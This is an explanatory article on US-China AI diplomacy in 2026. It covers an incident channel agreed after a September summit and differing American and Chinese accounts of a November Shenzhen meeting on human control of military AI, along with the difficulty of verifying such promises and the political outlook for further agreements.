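Talks between the United States and China in 2026 produced an incident channel, but no exchange of information about capabilities. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced the channel and an AI dialogue planned for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. China's foreign ministry issued a one-page statement that gave few details but promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

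Trump made clear that the channel would not lead to wider openness. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters that day. He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two. Public measurements of released models suggest a lead of four to eight months. Trump may have been thinking of secret models, or he may have been exaggerating, and his refusal to open up leaves Beijing unable to check which. He also reasoned like the confident leader in Stafford and Trager's model, who sees nothing to gain from a bargain.

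Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments described the AI part of the meeting differently:

| | What the leaders agreed or said about AI |
|---|---|
| American account | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions |
| Chinese accounts | Xinhua reported Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control; the official summary promised more cooperation on AI |

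Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's remarks and Xinhua's report, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* includes the official Chinese summary. Both governments support human control, but only Bessent described a specific limit on military action. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

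A promise to keep humans involved could calm the fear that automated weapons will start a war by themselves. It does not reveal who is ahead or where the data centres are, which may be why two rivals could discuss it easily. But neither side could readily check that the other was keeping the promise. A weapon that waits for human approval may look the same from outside as one that does not, and its owner might be able to remove the requirement with a software update.

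Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of the year, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two. CNA noted that China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, the part of the race that would be easiest to count, and the new American controls had come out three days earlier. Most of what the two leaders have agreed still rests on their personal relationship.

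That relationship may not last as a basis for agreement. Trump's party had lost both chambers of Congress earlier that month, and the research economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. But uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or unrest at home can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, thinks Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. If so, Beijing has a reason to settle what it can before he leaves office in January 2029.
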